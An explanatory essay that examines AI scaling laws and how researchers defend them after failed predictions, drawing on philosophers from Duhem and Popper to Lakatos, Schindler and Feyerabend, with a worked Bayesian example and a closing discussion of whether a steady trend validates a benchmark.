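# Auxiliary hypotheses and ad hoc rescues of AI scaling laws

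## Scaling laws and what counts as a break in one

An AI scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one, fit a curve to the results and extend it to much larger models. Large training runs cost too much for trial and error, so developers use these curves to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on.

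Sometimes a large model misses the curve that a scaling law predicted for it. Its developers can then give up the law, or they can keep it and change another assumption behind the prediction, such as that the training went well, that the data stayed the same, or that they counted the model's size correctly. Philosophers of science call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis, and they call a change to it ad hoc if it explains the result but predicts nothing else that anyone later confirms. Researchers have changed the assumptions around scaling laws many times since 2020, and some of those changes taught them something new about training. But once defenders of a curve can explain every miss by changing an assumption, a steady trend is no longer evidence for anything, including the belief that the scores on the vertical axis measure a real ability.

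### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Most scaling laws concern language models, which learn to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The model's loss is the average of this error over held-out text, which is text not used in training, and a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2.3 nats means, roughly, that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one in ten. No model can reach zero loss, because the text people write is not perfectly predictable.

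Three quantities can go on the horizontal axis. The number of parameters (N), the adjustable numbers inside the model, measures its size. Training tokens (D) measure how much text it is trained on. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and is approximately 6ND. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The horizontal axis therefore rests on an assumption, because this approximation leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that the approximation may fail for models built to take in very long documents.

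### The power law

The best-known early version came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Where text was plentiful and training ran nearly to completion, the loss followed a power law:

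L(N) = (N_c/N)^a, with a ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

N_c is a fitted constant that depends on how researchers split text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it. The exponent a matters more, because it fixes how fast the loss falls. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent, whatever the value of N_c. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.93 for one with 15 billion, and 1.62 for one with 150 billion. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

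In a power law, equal ratios on one side always go with equal ratios on the other, and this is why it makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = a log N_c − a log N,

which has the form of a straight line with slope −a. A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by ratio, so the distance from 1 million to 10 million is the same as the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion, and each such step to the right brings the same drop. A bend therefore signals a departure from the law. Small departures are easy to overlook, though. On a plot that covers six orders of magnitude in size, a miss of 5 per cent barely shows, yet it is worth a doubling of the model.

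Nobody has derived the line from deeper principles. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count scaling laws among the field's best empirical regularities, but add that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings. Anyone who extends the line therefore relies on a pattern that has held so far, with no known mechanism to indicate where it should stop.

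### Three claims under one name

People use "scaling law" for at least three claims, and the assumptions multiply from one to the next.

The narrowest claim is that loss falls along a predictable curve as compute, data or parameters grow, on a fixed data distribution (the same mix of text throughout). It requires a single family of models that differ only in scale, competent training at every size, and enough of the other resources that none of them becomes the bottleneck. Constants fitted to one family often do not hold for another. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 models from more than 40 families and often found dramatic differences between families in all five constants of their formula. The curve also depends on the text used to measure loss. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), loss on one body of text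 predicts loss on another by a shifted power law, and the training data determine which one. Within these limits, the evidence for the claim is good.

A broader claim is that scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering questions, rise predictably with compute or with falling loss. Kaplan and colleagues left this open and wrote that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Predicting a score from loss requires further assumptions. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the common method assumes that average loss contains everything needed to predict the score, and that the score follows a logistic curve, an S-shape running from chance level up to a ceiling. A forecaster must also assume that the test measures the ability it is named for.

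These assumptions often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The results also depended on which held-out text the researchers used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two different web collections fell on the same curve when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but on separate curves when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which training collection looked better.

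The figure of 39 per cent may depend on the models and methods used as well as on the tasks. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed models from two existing projects and acknowledge that the two may share biases. One task, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in the project that supplied the 46 tasks but appeared to show none in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better methods may raise the share, but until then a forecaster has to establish the relation between loss and score separately for each task.

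The broadest claim is that the best available score rises steadily with calendar time. Strictly speaking, this is a trend over time rather than a scaling law, because a date is not a property of a model and does not itself cause improvement. For the line to stay steady, developers must keep raising their spending on compute at a regular pace, new methods must keep arriving, the test must still leave room for higher scores, and the rule for which models count must stay the same. The contributions of these factors are hard to separate because no one can rerun a past year with half the budget.

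Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A model's loss can fall exactly on the predicted curve while its score on a particular test stays flat, as the 28 irregular tasks show. A cut in spending would flatten the trend over time without changing the loss curve. That trend could also continue after a loss curve failed, if developers found another way to raise scores. Nguyen (2026) argues more generally in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions such as "more compute improves performance" typically hold only within closely related settings.

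### When a result breaks a trend

A trend break is a result outside the range that researchers could expect from the fitted curve, whether better or worse than predicted. On a plot of loss, points above the line are worse than predicted and points below it are better; on a plot of test scores, the reverse holds. Both kinds of result count because a law that predicts performance fails whenever its prediction is wrong by more than the margin. That margin depends on the noise, the fitting range and the prediction interval, and researchers have to state all three before they call a result a break. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the result can choose whether it counts as a break.

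Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with different losses. Kaplan and colleagues estimated this variation at roughly 0.02 in their own runs. Across the wider literature, Choshen and colleagues found differences of up to about 4 per cent, and they regard an error of 4 per cent as the best that a scaling law usually achieves. Under the 2020 exponent, a difference of that size is most of the improvement from doubling the model's size. The 15-billion-parameter model in the example above has a predicted loss of 1.93 nats, but its actual loss could fall anywhere between about 1.86 and 2.01 without giving a reason to doubt the law. Mistakes in code can change the loss by more. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, fixed inconsistencies in their code, and the two resulting versions of one model differ in loss by 40 per cent.

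The fitting range is the span of sizes, data and compute over which the researchers have actual runs. A failed prediction within that range suggests a fault in the curve or the run, whereas one outside it may only mean that the curve was extrapolated too far. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated, and only 13 of the 51 papers in their survey trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model in the OLMo family to within 1 per cent from partly trained models of 1 billion parameters. The same method, which takes the size terms of the law from an earlier study, did badly on the OPT family, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters. Predictions for that model were off by 37 per cent when extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent from 13 billion and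 15 per cent from 30 billion.

Kaplan and colleagues were unusually explicit about where their own scaling laws would stop holding. Two of their curves, one for compute and one for data, contradict each other if extended to around 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, so a failure at that scale would be consistent with their claims.

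A prediction interval is the range within which a new result should fall with a stated probability. Papers that report only a single best-fitting curve leave it out, which can hide a lot of uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the most widely used formula, a five-parameter version from 2022, by the standard procedure. They then searched for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most and least optimistic of these curves differed in the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

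Part of that spread comes from the standard fitting procedure, which stopped short of the best possible fit on all four sets, by between 2 and 180 per cent. Better fitting does not always remove the spread. On artificial data, two curves whose fitting error was provably within 1 per cent of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75 in compute. The band also covers only the choice of curve, not the added noise of a new run.

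The band allows for a hundredfold difference in compute, so many results that look like breaks are compatible with some curve that fits the earlier data well. A researcher who declares the law broken because of one disappointing model may have refuted only one fit among many. But such a wide band also rules out very little, so the law passes its tests easily, and passing them is weak evidence for it.

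### Four ways to restore the fit

A rescue is any change researchers make that restores the fit after a trend break. The term is neutral, since a rescue may turn out to be right. The rescues since 2020 fall into four kinds. The first of the well-known papers, by Kaplan and colleagues, has an example of each kind of change, although they made the changes while building their law, not while defending it.

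- **Add a variable.** Researchers bring a further quantity into the equation, as when the 2020 paper combined parameters and training tokens in one formula, because on a small dataset a larger model eventually stops improving.
- **Change an axis.** Researchers plot the results against a different quantity, as when the same paper left embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) out of the parameter count and models of different depths fell onto a single line.
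- **Split the line.** Researchers declare that one law holds on one side of a boundary and another beyond it, as when runs on only about 20 million tokens missed the fit and the explanation offered was that so little text might be "a different regime".
- **Leave a model out.** Researchers drop the offending points from the fit, as happened in 2020 with networks of a single layer, which made a visible lump in the plot of loss against compute.

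Changing an axis has a respectable history in physics, and Simon and colleagues remark that most large-scale statistics of neural networks look lawless, at least until someone plots them against the right quantity. It is hard to tell the right quantity from one that merely straightens the line, and readers can try only if they know what was changed. Kaplan and colleagues disclosed all four of their choices, but many others have disclosed less. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 28 of the 51 papers described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied the analysis code.

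## How philosophers separate a sound rescue from an ad hoc one

When researchers disclose a change to a scaling law, readers can see what they adjusted but must still judge whether the adjustment was justified. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for more than a century, mostly with examples from astronomy and physics. They largely agree that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false, but they disagree about what makes one repair better than another. Some ask whether scientists can test the repair, some whether its further predictions come true, and some whether anyone had a good reason to believe it in the first place.

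### What a failed prediction shows

In the simplest picture of refutation, a theory implies an observation, the observation does not occur, and the theory is therefore false. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, pointed out in 1906 that science rarely works like this, because a theory on its own predicts very little. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not tell an astronomer where to look for Mars tonight. For that, the astronomer also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, write out the corrected argument, with T for the theory, A1 to An for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the observation:

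If T and A1 and A2 and … and An, then O.

Not O.

Therefore not T, or not A1, or not A2, …, or not An.

The conclusion is a list of suspects. At least one of them is false, and the argument does not identify which.

If the developer of the 15-billion-parameter model measures a loss of 2.10 nats instead of the predicted 1.93, the miss is about 9 per cent, well outside the usual margin. Besides the power law, the prediction assumed correct code, enough training text of the right kind, and the same way of counting parameters and measuring loss as in 2020. The miss could be due to any of these assumptions being false.

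The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change their other beliefs drastically enough, as Buchholz and Raidl (2022) recount in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*. But this only shows that a rescue is always available, and some rescues may still be more reasonable than others.

### Popper: a rescue must not make the theory harder to test

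The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and he judged rescues by the same standard. As Schindler explains in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018), Popper thought that an added hypothesis that implies only the troublesome result makes the theory less falsifiable, because that result no longer counts against it. Popper accepted a rescue if the added hypothesis also made new predictions, because these give the theory more ways to fail.

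Popper also thought that falsifiability comes in degrees. In an example that Buchholz and Raidl describe, he compared the claim that a law of nature is a straight line with the claim that it is a parabola. The straight line is easier to refute because it is a special case of a parabola, so more possible results conflict with it. Any two points lie on some straight line, so it takes at least three points to refute the first claim, and at least four to refute the second. Similarly, a researcher who replaces a straight line on logarithmic axes with a curve that has one more adjustable constant may well be right, but the new curve rules out fewer results and needs more data before a good fit is equally strong evidence.

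The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied an extreme form of this loss of content in geometry before he turned to science. In his dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*, students attack Euler's formula, which says that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. A cube satisfies the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame does not (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). A defender can restrict the formula to "normal" solids, meaning those without holes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), this reduces what the formula claims, and at the limit the defender asserts only that it holds for all solids for which it holds. The restriction also excludes some solids that can satisfy the formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it.

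The claim that well-trained models follow a scaling law can become empty in the same way. If a model's distance from the curve is the only sign that it was badly trained, then "well trained" means "on the curve", and the claim is true by definition.

Popper's main example of an ad hoc rescue turned out to be independently testable. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, and found no effect. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald saved the ether by supposing that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz granted that this looked far-fetched. Popper cited the contraction hypothesis as a rescue that nobody could test independently of the result that prompted it. As Schindler recounts, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959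 that it did make a separate prediction, about what happens when the apparatus changes speed and not only direction. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already run that experiment, and the result went against the hypothesis. Popper conceded the point but still considered the contraction hypothesis less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity.

Testability is therefore too weak a requirement, because a rescue can meet it by making a prediction that fails. The requirement can also miss rescues that look plainly ad hoc. Schindler gives the example of someone who believes that bread nourishes, learns of a harmful batch, and now believes that all bread nourishes except bread from one region of France. This amendment does not seem to make the belief less testable.

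### Neptune, Vulcan and research programmes

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing unseen matter. Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and in 1845 and 1846 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune in 1846, within about one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun also moves round faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades without a confirmed sighting. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the discrepancy with general relativity, which needs no extra planet.

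The Neptune and Vulcan rescues had the same logical form. Both kept Newton's laws, added an unseen body, and predicted where observers would find it. If anything, Vulcan had more support when it was proposed, because the discovery of Neptune had shown that the method worked. They differed only in that astronomers found Neptune and never found Vulcan.

Lakatos built his account of science around cases like these. In a 1970 essay he argued that we should judge research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a hard core. The hard core of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists leave the core alone and change the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which Lakatos called the protective belt. The core also suggests how to change the belt, and he called these suggestions the positive heuristic. For a Newtonian, for example,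 an irregular orbit is a reason to look for another body whose gravity could cause it.

On this view, protecting the core is legitimate if it leads to successful new predictions. A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if it predicts something that earlier versions, rival programmes and common opinion did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. *Science as Successful Prediction* quotes Lakatos's requirement that a theory have "corroborated excess empirical content over its predecessor (or rival)". A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose adherents had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrially developed society and explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

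Lakatos did not think unexplained results alone counted against a research programme, since every programme has them. Newton's theory could not fully explain Mercury's orbit for decades, and Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar distinguished three senses of "ad hoc". A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it makes no new predictions, ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions but nobody has confirmed them, and ad hoc₃ if it does not grow out of the programme's positive heuristic. The labels are useful because critics who call a rescue ad hoc often have only one of these faults in mind. The Vulcan hypothesis was only ad hoc₂, since it made a clear prediction and followed from the way Newtonians worked, but the planet was not there.

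For scaling laws, the hard core might be the claim that performance improves predictably with scale. The belt would include the choice of variables, the way of counting parameters, and the assumptions that training was competent and that a test measures the ability it is named for. Researchers who accept a test as valid because its scores follow the law cannot also count those scores as evidence for the law. All four kinds of rescue change the belt. Adding a variable, for example, is progressive if the new formula predicts the loss for combinations of model size and data that nobody has tried, and later runs confirm those predictions. The scheme does not settle whether any result could count against the core itself, and critics have long complained that nothing could count against the broadest claims for scale.

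### Which predictions count as new

Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody yet knew it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades before 1915, so on this definition Einstein's explanation of it did not make general relativity any more progressive than Newton's theory. Yet most physicists regarded that explanation as one of general relativity's great successes. Lakatos later accepted Zahar's amendment, under which a known fact can still count as novel if no rival predicts it and scientists did not devise the programme's core to explain it. Mercury's orbit could then count, because Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some might regard the amendment itself as suspiciously ad hoc, but it improves on the original.

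John Worrall, who studied under Lakatos, developed the idea into what philosophers call use-novelty. On this account, evidence supports a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, regardless of which came first. In a passage that Schindler quotes, Worrall connected this to rescues, writing that the low value scientists put on ad hoc explanations and the high value they put on genuine predictions are "at root the same phenomenon".

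Use-novelty applies directly to fitted curves, because researchers set the constants from data. A power law has two constants, so two training runs are enough to fix them, and those two runs do nothing to confirm the result. Further runs in the same fit test whether the curve has the right shape. A run kept out of the fit tests both the shape and the constants. The run's age doesn't matter, so a three-year-old model left out of the fit counts as novel, while one finished last week does not if its loss was used in the fit.

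This standard is hard to apply because researchers who know how an old model performed may choose a formula that suits it, even if they never enter its loss in the calculation. Readers cannot check for this in the published fit, so a forecast published before a run is better evidence than one reconstructed afterwards.

### When a theory has earned a defence

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started by asking whether a theory in trouble is worth saving at all. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that it is if it has already made predictions that were both precise and unexpected. Its defenders may then change parts outside the core, provided that they derive the change from the core and that it leads to something new. According to *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl combined Popper's falsificationism with Lakatos's idea of progress to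 appraise theories by their track record.

Precision matters because vague predictions come true too easily. A correct forecast that a larger model will have a lower loss gives a scaling law almost no support, since everyone expects that anyway. A close forecast of the loss itself, like the one for the OLMo model, gives much more support, though the same method's large misses on OPT should also be counted.

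Successful forecasts also mainly support other forecasts of the same kind. If researchers have forecast loss accurately within one family of models, they have a reason to suspect a fault in the training when the next model in that family falls short. Their success with loss gives them much less reason to defend a failed forecast of test scores, which depends on further assumptions with a poor record of their own.

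### Reasons for believing the rescue

Many philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only support is the result that prompted it. In 1975 Jarrett Leplin proposed a more elaborate definition, which Schindler reports as a dozen conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. One is that other accepted theories offer no reason to propose the hypothesis. Another is that there is good reason to connect the anomaly with other problems the theory faces, so the rescue fixes only part of what is wrong. Schindler objects that a theory with only one known problem can also need an ad hoc rescue, which Leplin's definition excludes. The condition about other problems is still a useful warning sign. If several developers' largest models fall short in the same way, a separate excuse for each is less convincing than one explanation for all of them.

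Schindler's more basic objection is that independent support is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hypothesis to avoid being ad hoc. He finds no evidence that astronomers regarded the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc in the months before anyone had seen the planet. Physicists did complain that the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of elementary particles, was arbitrary, partly because it contains many numbers that they must take from experiments. The complaints remained after physicists found the Higgs particle, which is strong independent support. Schindler's most extreme case is the suggestion that God placed fossils in the rocks to test people's faith. Every newly discovered fossil would support it further, but it would still be ad hoc. He grants that critics could dismiss the fossil hypothesis as too vague to test, or could insist that the new support be of a different kind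 from the old.

Schindler defines a hypothesis that saves a theory from a contrary result as ad hoc if it is arbitrary, meaning that neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. When one of them does give such a reason, he says the hypothesis coheres with it. Newton's theory gave astronomers a reason to expect another planet near Uranus, because in that theory bodies pull on each other. Ptolemy's followers, who placed the Earth at the centre, had no comparable reason for one of their rules about Mercury and Venus. The two planets never appear more than about 28 and 47 degrees from the Sun, and the rule ensured this by keeping the centres of the planets' smaller circles on the line from the Earth to the Sun. In Copernicus's system the limits follow without such a rule, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

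An ad hoc hypothesis can still be true. Copernicus had to suppose that the stars were far more distant than people thought, because otherwise their positions should have shifted visibly as the Earth went round the Sun. Schindler counts this as ad hoc because it clashed with the background knowledge of the time, but astronomers measured the tiny shift in 1838. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in an ad hoc way, and physicists worked for decades to find good reasons for it. Schindler concludes that scientists should balance avoiding ad hoc hypotheses with other aims, such as agreement with the data.

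Some writers doubt that ad hocness is a real property of hypotheses. The historian Gerald Holton linked judgements of ad hocness to taste, and J. C. Hunt concluded in 2012 that there are only hypotheses, some of which strike some scientists as ad hoc. Schindler replies that if this were right, anyone could patch any theory at will and no one could object. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* offers a definition closer to his own, in which a solution is ad hoc if no explanation backs it or it fails to diagnose the problem. By that standard, "the training must have gone wrong" is ad hoc until someone identifies what went wrong.

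Lakatos's and Schindler's accounts differ on Vulcan. For Lakatos, the Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc₂ because its prediction failed. For Schindler, it seems to have been no more ad hoc than the Neptune hypothesis, because Newton's theory supplied the same reason for both. Scientists can use coherence to judge whether a rescue was reasonable to propose, and confirmed predictions to judge whether to go on believing it.

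A rescue of a scaling law has to be judged mostly by whether evidence confirms it, because without a deeper theory behind the curves, the law itself seldom gives a reason to prefer one rescue over another. Background knowledge about training can give such a reason, for example if engineers know that a certain setting becomes unstable in large models.

### Feyerabend's objection

Astronomers took less than a year to confirm Neptune and nearly three centuries to confirm the shift in the positions of the stars. Lakatos accepted both defences as rational and insisted that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to abandon a programme, because a defender can always reply that the confirmed prediction is still to come.

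Adding a time limit does not solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Feyerabend's argument as a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes abandon one that was about to recover. Lakatos's criterion would then exclude good science, which was his own complaint against Popper's. If scientists may carry on, his criterion forbids nothing.

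Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists or the bodies that fund them. He allowed scientists to persist with a degenerating programme if they openly admitted that it had produced no new predictions, or only false ones. Feyerabend answered that this resembles a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the matter as an open problem, although Alan Musgrave, one of the entry's authors, attempted an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976.

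One episode lends some support to Feyerabend's worry. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the research programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of very large IQ gains between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Anyone who had stopped funding environmental research because of Urbach's argument would have made a mistake.

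The reply about appraisal doesn't much help a developer who must decide this month whether to pay for a larger run. Developers can set the missing time limit themselves by writing down, before the run, which result would make them give up which assumption. This limit is a practical decision about money, not a claim that the programme has failed, but it prevents the defender from moving the deadline after seeing the result.

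### A worked case with probabilities

Duhem's problem can be treated numerically, by calculating how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each assumption. Suppose a large model falls short of its predicted performance. Before the run, the researchers gave the scaling law a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis that the model would be trained well a probability of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. A shortfall has a probability of 0 if both are true and 0.5 otherwise.

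| Scaling law | Training | Probability before | Chance of a shortfall | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Poor | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| False | Good | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| False | Poor | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of a shortfall, which gives 0, 0.18, 0.03 and 0.02, then divided by the sum of those products, 0.23. The shortfall lowers the probability of the law from 0.9 to 0.78 and the probability of good training from 0.6 to 0.13. The researchers are right to blame the training, because it was the weaker assumption before the run began.

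If independent checks had already put the probability of good training at 0.98, the same shortfall would lower the probability of the law to 0.15 and that of good training only to 0.83. The probability the researchers gave the law before the run is the same in both cases, and so is the result, so the difference comes entirely from how well they had checked the auxiliary hypothesis.

The reason is clearer in odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes 9 to 1 in favour of the law. If the law is false, a shortfall has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, a shortfall can occur only when training was poor, so its probability is 0.5 × (1 − a), where a is the probability of good training. Each shortfall therefore multiplies the odds on the law by 1 − a. With a at 0.6 the odds fall from 9 to 3.6, and with a at 0.98 they fall to 0.18. If a were close to zero, a shortfall would barely change the odds.

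Checking the training after the result also works. Suppose an audit passes 95 per cent of well-trained models and 10 per cent of badly trained ones. If the model passes, the probability of the law drops from 0.78 to 0.37. If it fails, the probability rises to 0.89, almost where it started. The audit therefore tests the law even though it doesn't use the scaling curve. It has to use evidence other than the shortfall, such as a search of the code for errors or a repeat run by another team, because researchers who infer bad training from the high loss alone count the same evidence twice.

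If four models fall short, and each had an independent 0.6 chance of good training, the law's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78, 0.59, 0.37 and then 0.19. This partly answers Feyerabend. Defenders still have no fixed date at which they must give up the law, but each new appeal to bad training lowers its probability by a larger proportion than the one before. The calculation assumes that training faults are unrelated. If all four models used the same code, and any fault in it would affect them all, the later shortfalls would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.78.

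These results depend on the estimates behind them, and the figure of 0.5 is a simplification. If a shortfall had a probability of 0.9 under a false law but only 0.2 under a true law with poor training, the first shortfall would lower the law's probability to 0.44. The estimate for good training is the easiest to abuse. Researchers who decide after a shortfall that the chance of good training was only 0.1 can keep the law's probability at 0.89, and they can do the same after the next shortfall. They need to settle that estimate before the run, for the same reason as the margin of error.

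### Applications to neural networks

Researchers have already applied some of these ideas to neural networks, though mostly to questions other than scaling. Doerig and colleagues defend neuroconnectionism, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics point out that tiny changes to an image can fool these networks but not a person, and conclude that the networks are false models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues answer that this refutes particular networks in the belt but not the core, which they describe as the use of networks as a language for stating theories about the brain. They use the failures to identify what the next models need, and judge the programme highly progressive.

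The verdict comes from people who work in the field, and the core they describe is unusually safe from refutation, because a language for stating theories can be useless but not false. A scaling law predicts numbers, so its defenders have fewer ways to protect it from contrary evidence, unless they also reduce the core to a general commitment to building larger models.

Buchholz and Raidl apply falsificationism to the training of machine learning models, which they liken to a search that replaces less accurate prediction rules with more accurate ones and tends towards simpler rules. They take from Lakatos the point that an acceptable auxiliary hypothesis must add content, not just reinterpret the theory to remove a contradiction.

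The closest application to rescues is *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025). They discuss three puzzles that have attracted thousands of citations, including double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. They argue that many papers offer a narrow ad hoc hypothesis that fits one puzzle and has no consequences elsewhere. To show how easy this is, they made up a theory that nobody would expect to be useful. They rounded the parameters of some networks to whole numbers, counted how many were prime, and found that the count tracked performance on new data, both in double descent and in grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples learns much later to handle new ones.

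The parody works because its hypothesis really does fit the data. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that fitting the data behind a hypothesis cannot establish its value, and that the hypothesis must have broader predictive power. This is close to the view of Lakatos and Worrall, but the two ultimately ask whether an explanation helps people build better systems. Lakatos would accept a true explanation with no practical use if it predicted new facts, but Jeffares and van der Schaar would give it little weight. They answer the objection that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful by saying that an estimate of usefulness may be noisy without being random.

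Double descent appears when researchers plot error against the number of parameters, but Jeffares and van der Schaar note that this number may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. They add that the effect generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggest that standard training methods that restrain overfitting may be the reason. If replacing the parameter count with another measure of complexity removes the bump in error, that rescue still needs testing on networks that were not used to choose the measure. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend practices such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they run the experiment, but find that work on these puzzles seldom follows them.

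## How a steady trend supports a measure, and when it stops doing so

When scores follow a scaling curve closely, researchers tend to take this as support for the test as well as the law. This is reasonable up to a point, because a test that depended mostly on luck, or that mixed unrelated skills haphazardly, would be unlikely to give scores that rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If scores do rise that way across many models, the test probably responds to something real that grows with scale.

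Suppose a valid test, one whose scores track the ability it is named for, gives a straight line half the time, and an invalid test gives one 5% of the time. A straight line is then ten times as probable if the test is valid. Someone who gave validity a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.91 after seeing a straight line.

The factor of ten depends on how invalid tests behave. Some would give noise, but others would give an orderly curve for the wrong reason, so a straight line is better evidence that a test measures something than that it measures what its name suggests. Larger models memorise more text, for example, so a reasoning test whose questions had leaked into the training data could show a smooth rise that came from memory. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses the term "proxy substitution" for a benchmark that measures success at a task instead of the capability it is supposed to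 measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes a similar point about psychological questionnaires, that a statistical model's good fit to people's answers does not yet establish what the questionnaire measures.

The reasoning is also circular. Researchers use the scores to test the law, and they trust the scores partly because the scores fit the law. Physicists had the same problem with temperature and took more than a century to deal with it.

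### Thermometers and the laws of heat

A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer. Checking this by plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature requires a thermometer that someone already trusts. A good theory of heat could predict how mercury expands, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to establish the theory. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws") in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

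Ability, like temperature, can't be observed directly. Researchers see a model's compute and its score, and anyone who fits a straight line to them assumes that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. Checking that assumption would require a second measure of ability that researchers already trust.

Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between those points. In the book's figures, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes reproduce, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. A law that plots as a straight line when measured with one of these thermometers plots as a curve when measured with the others.

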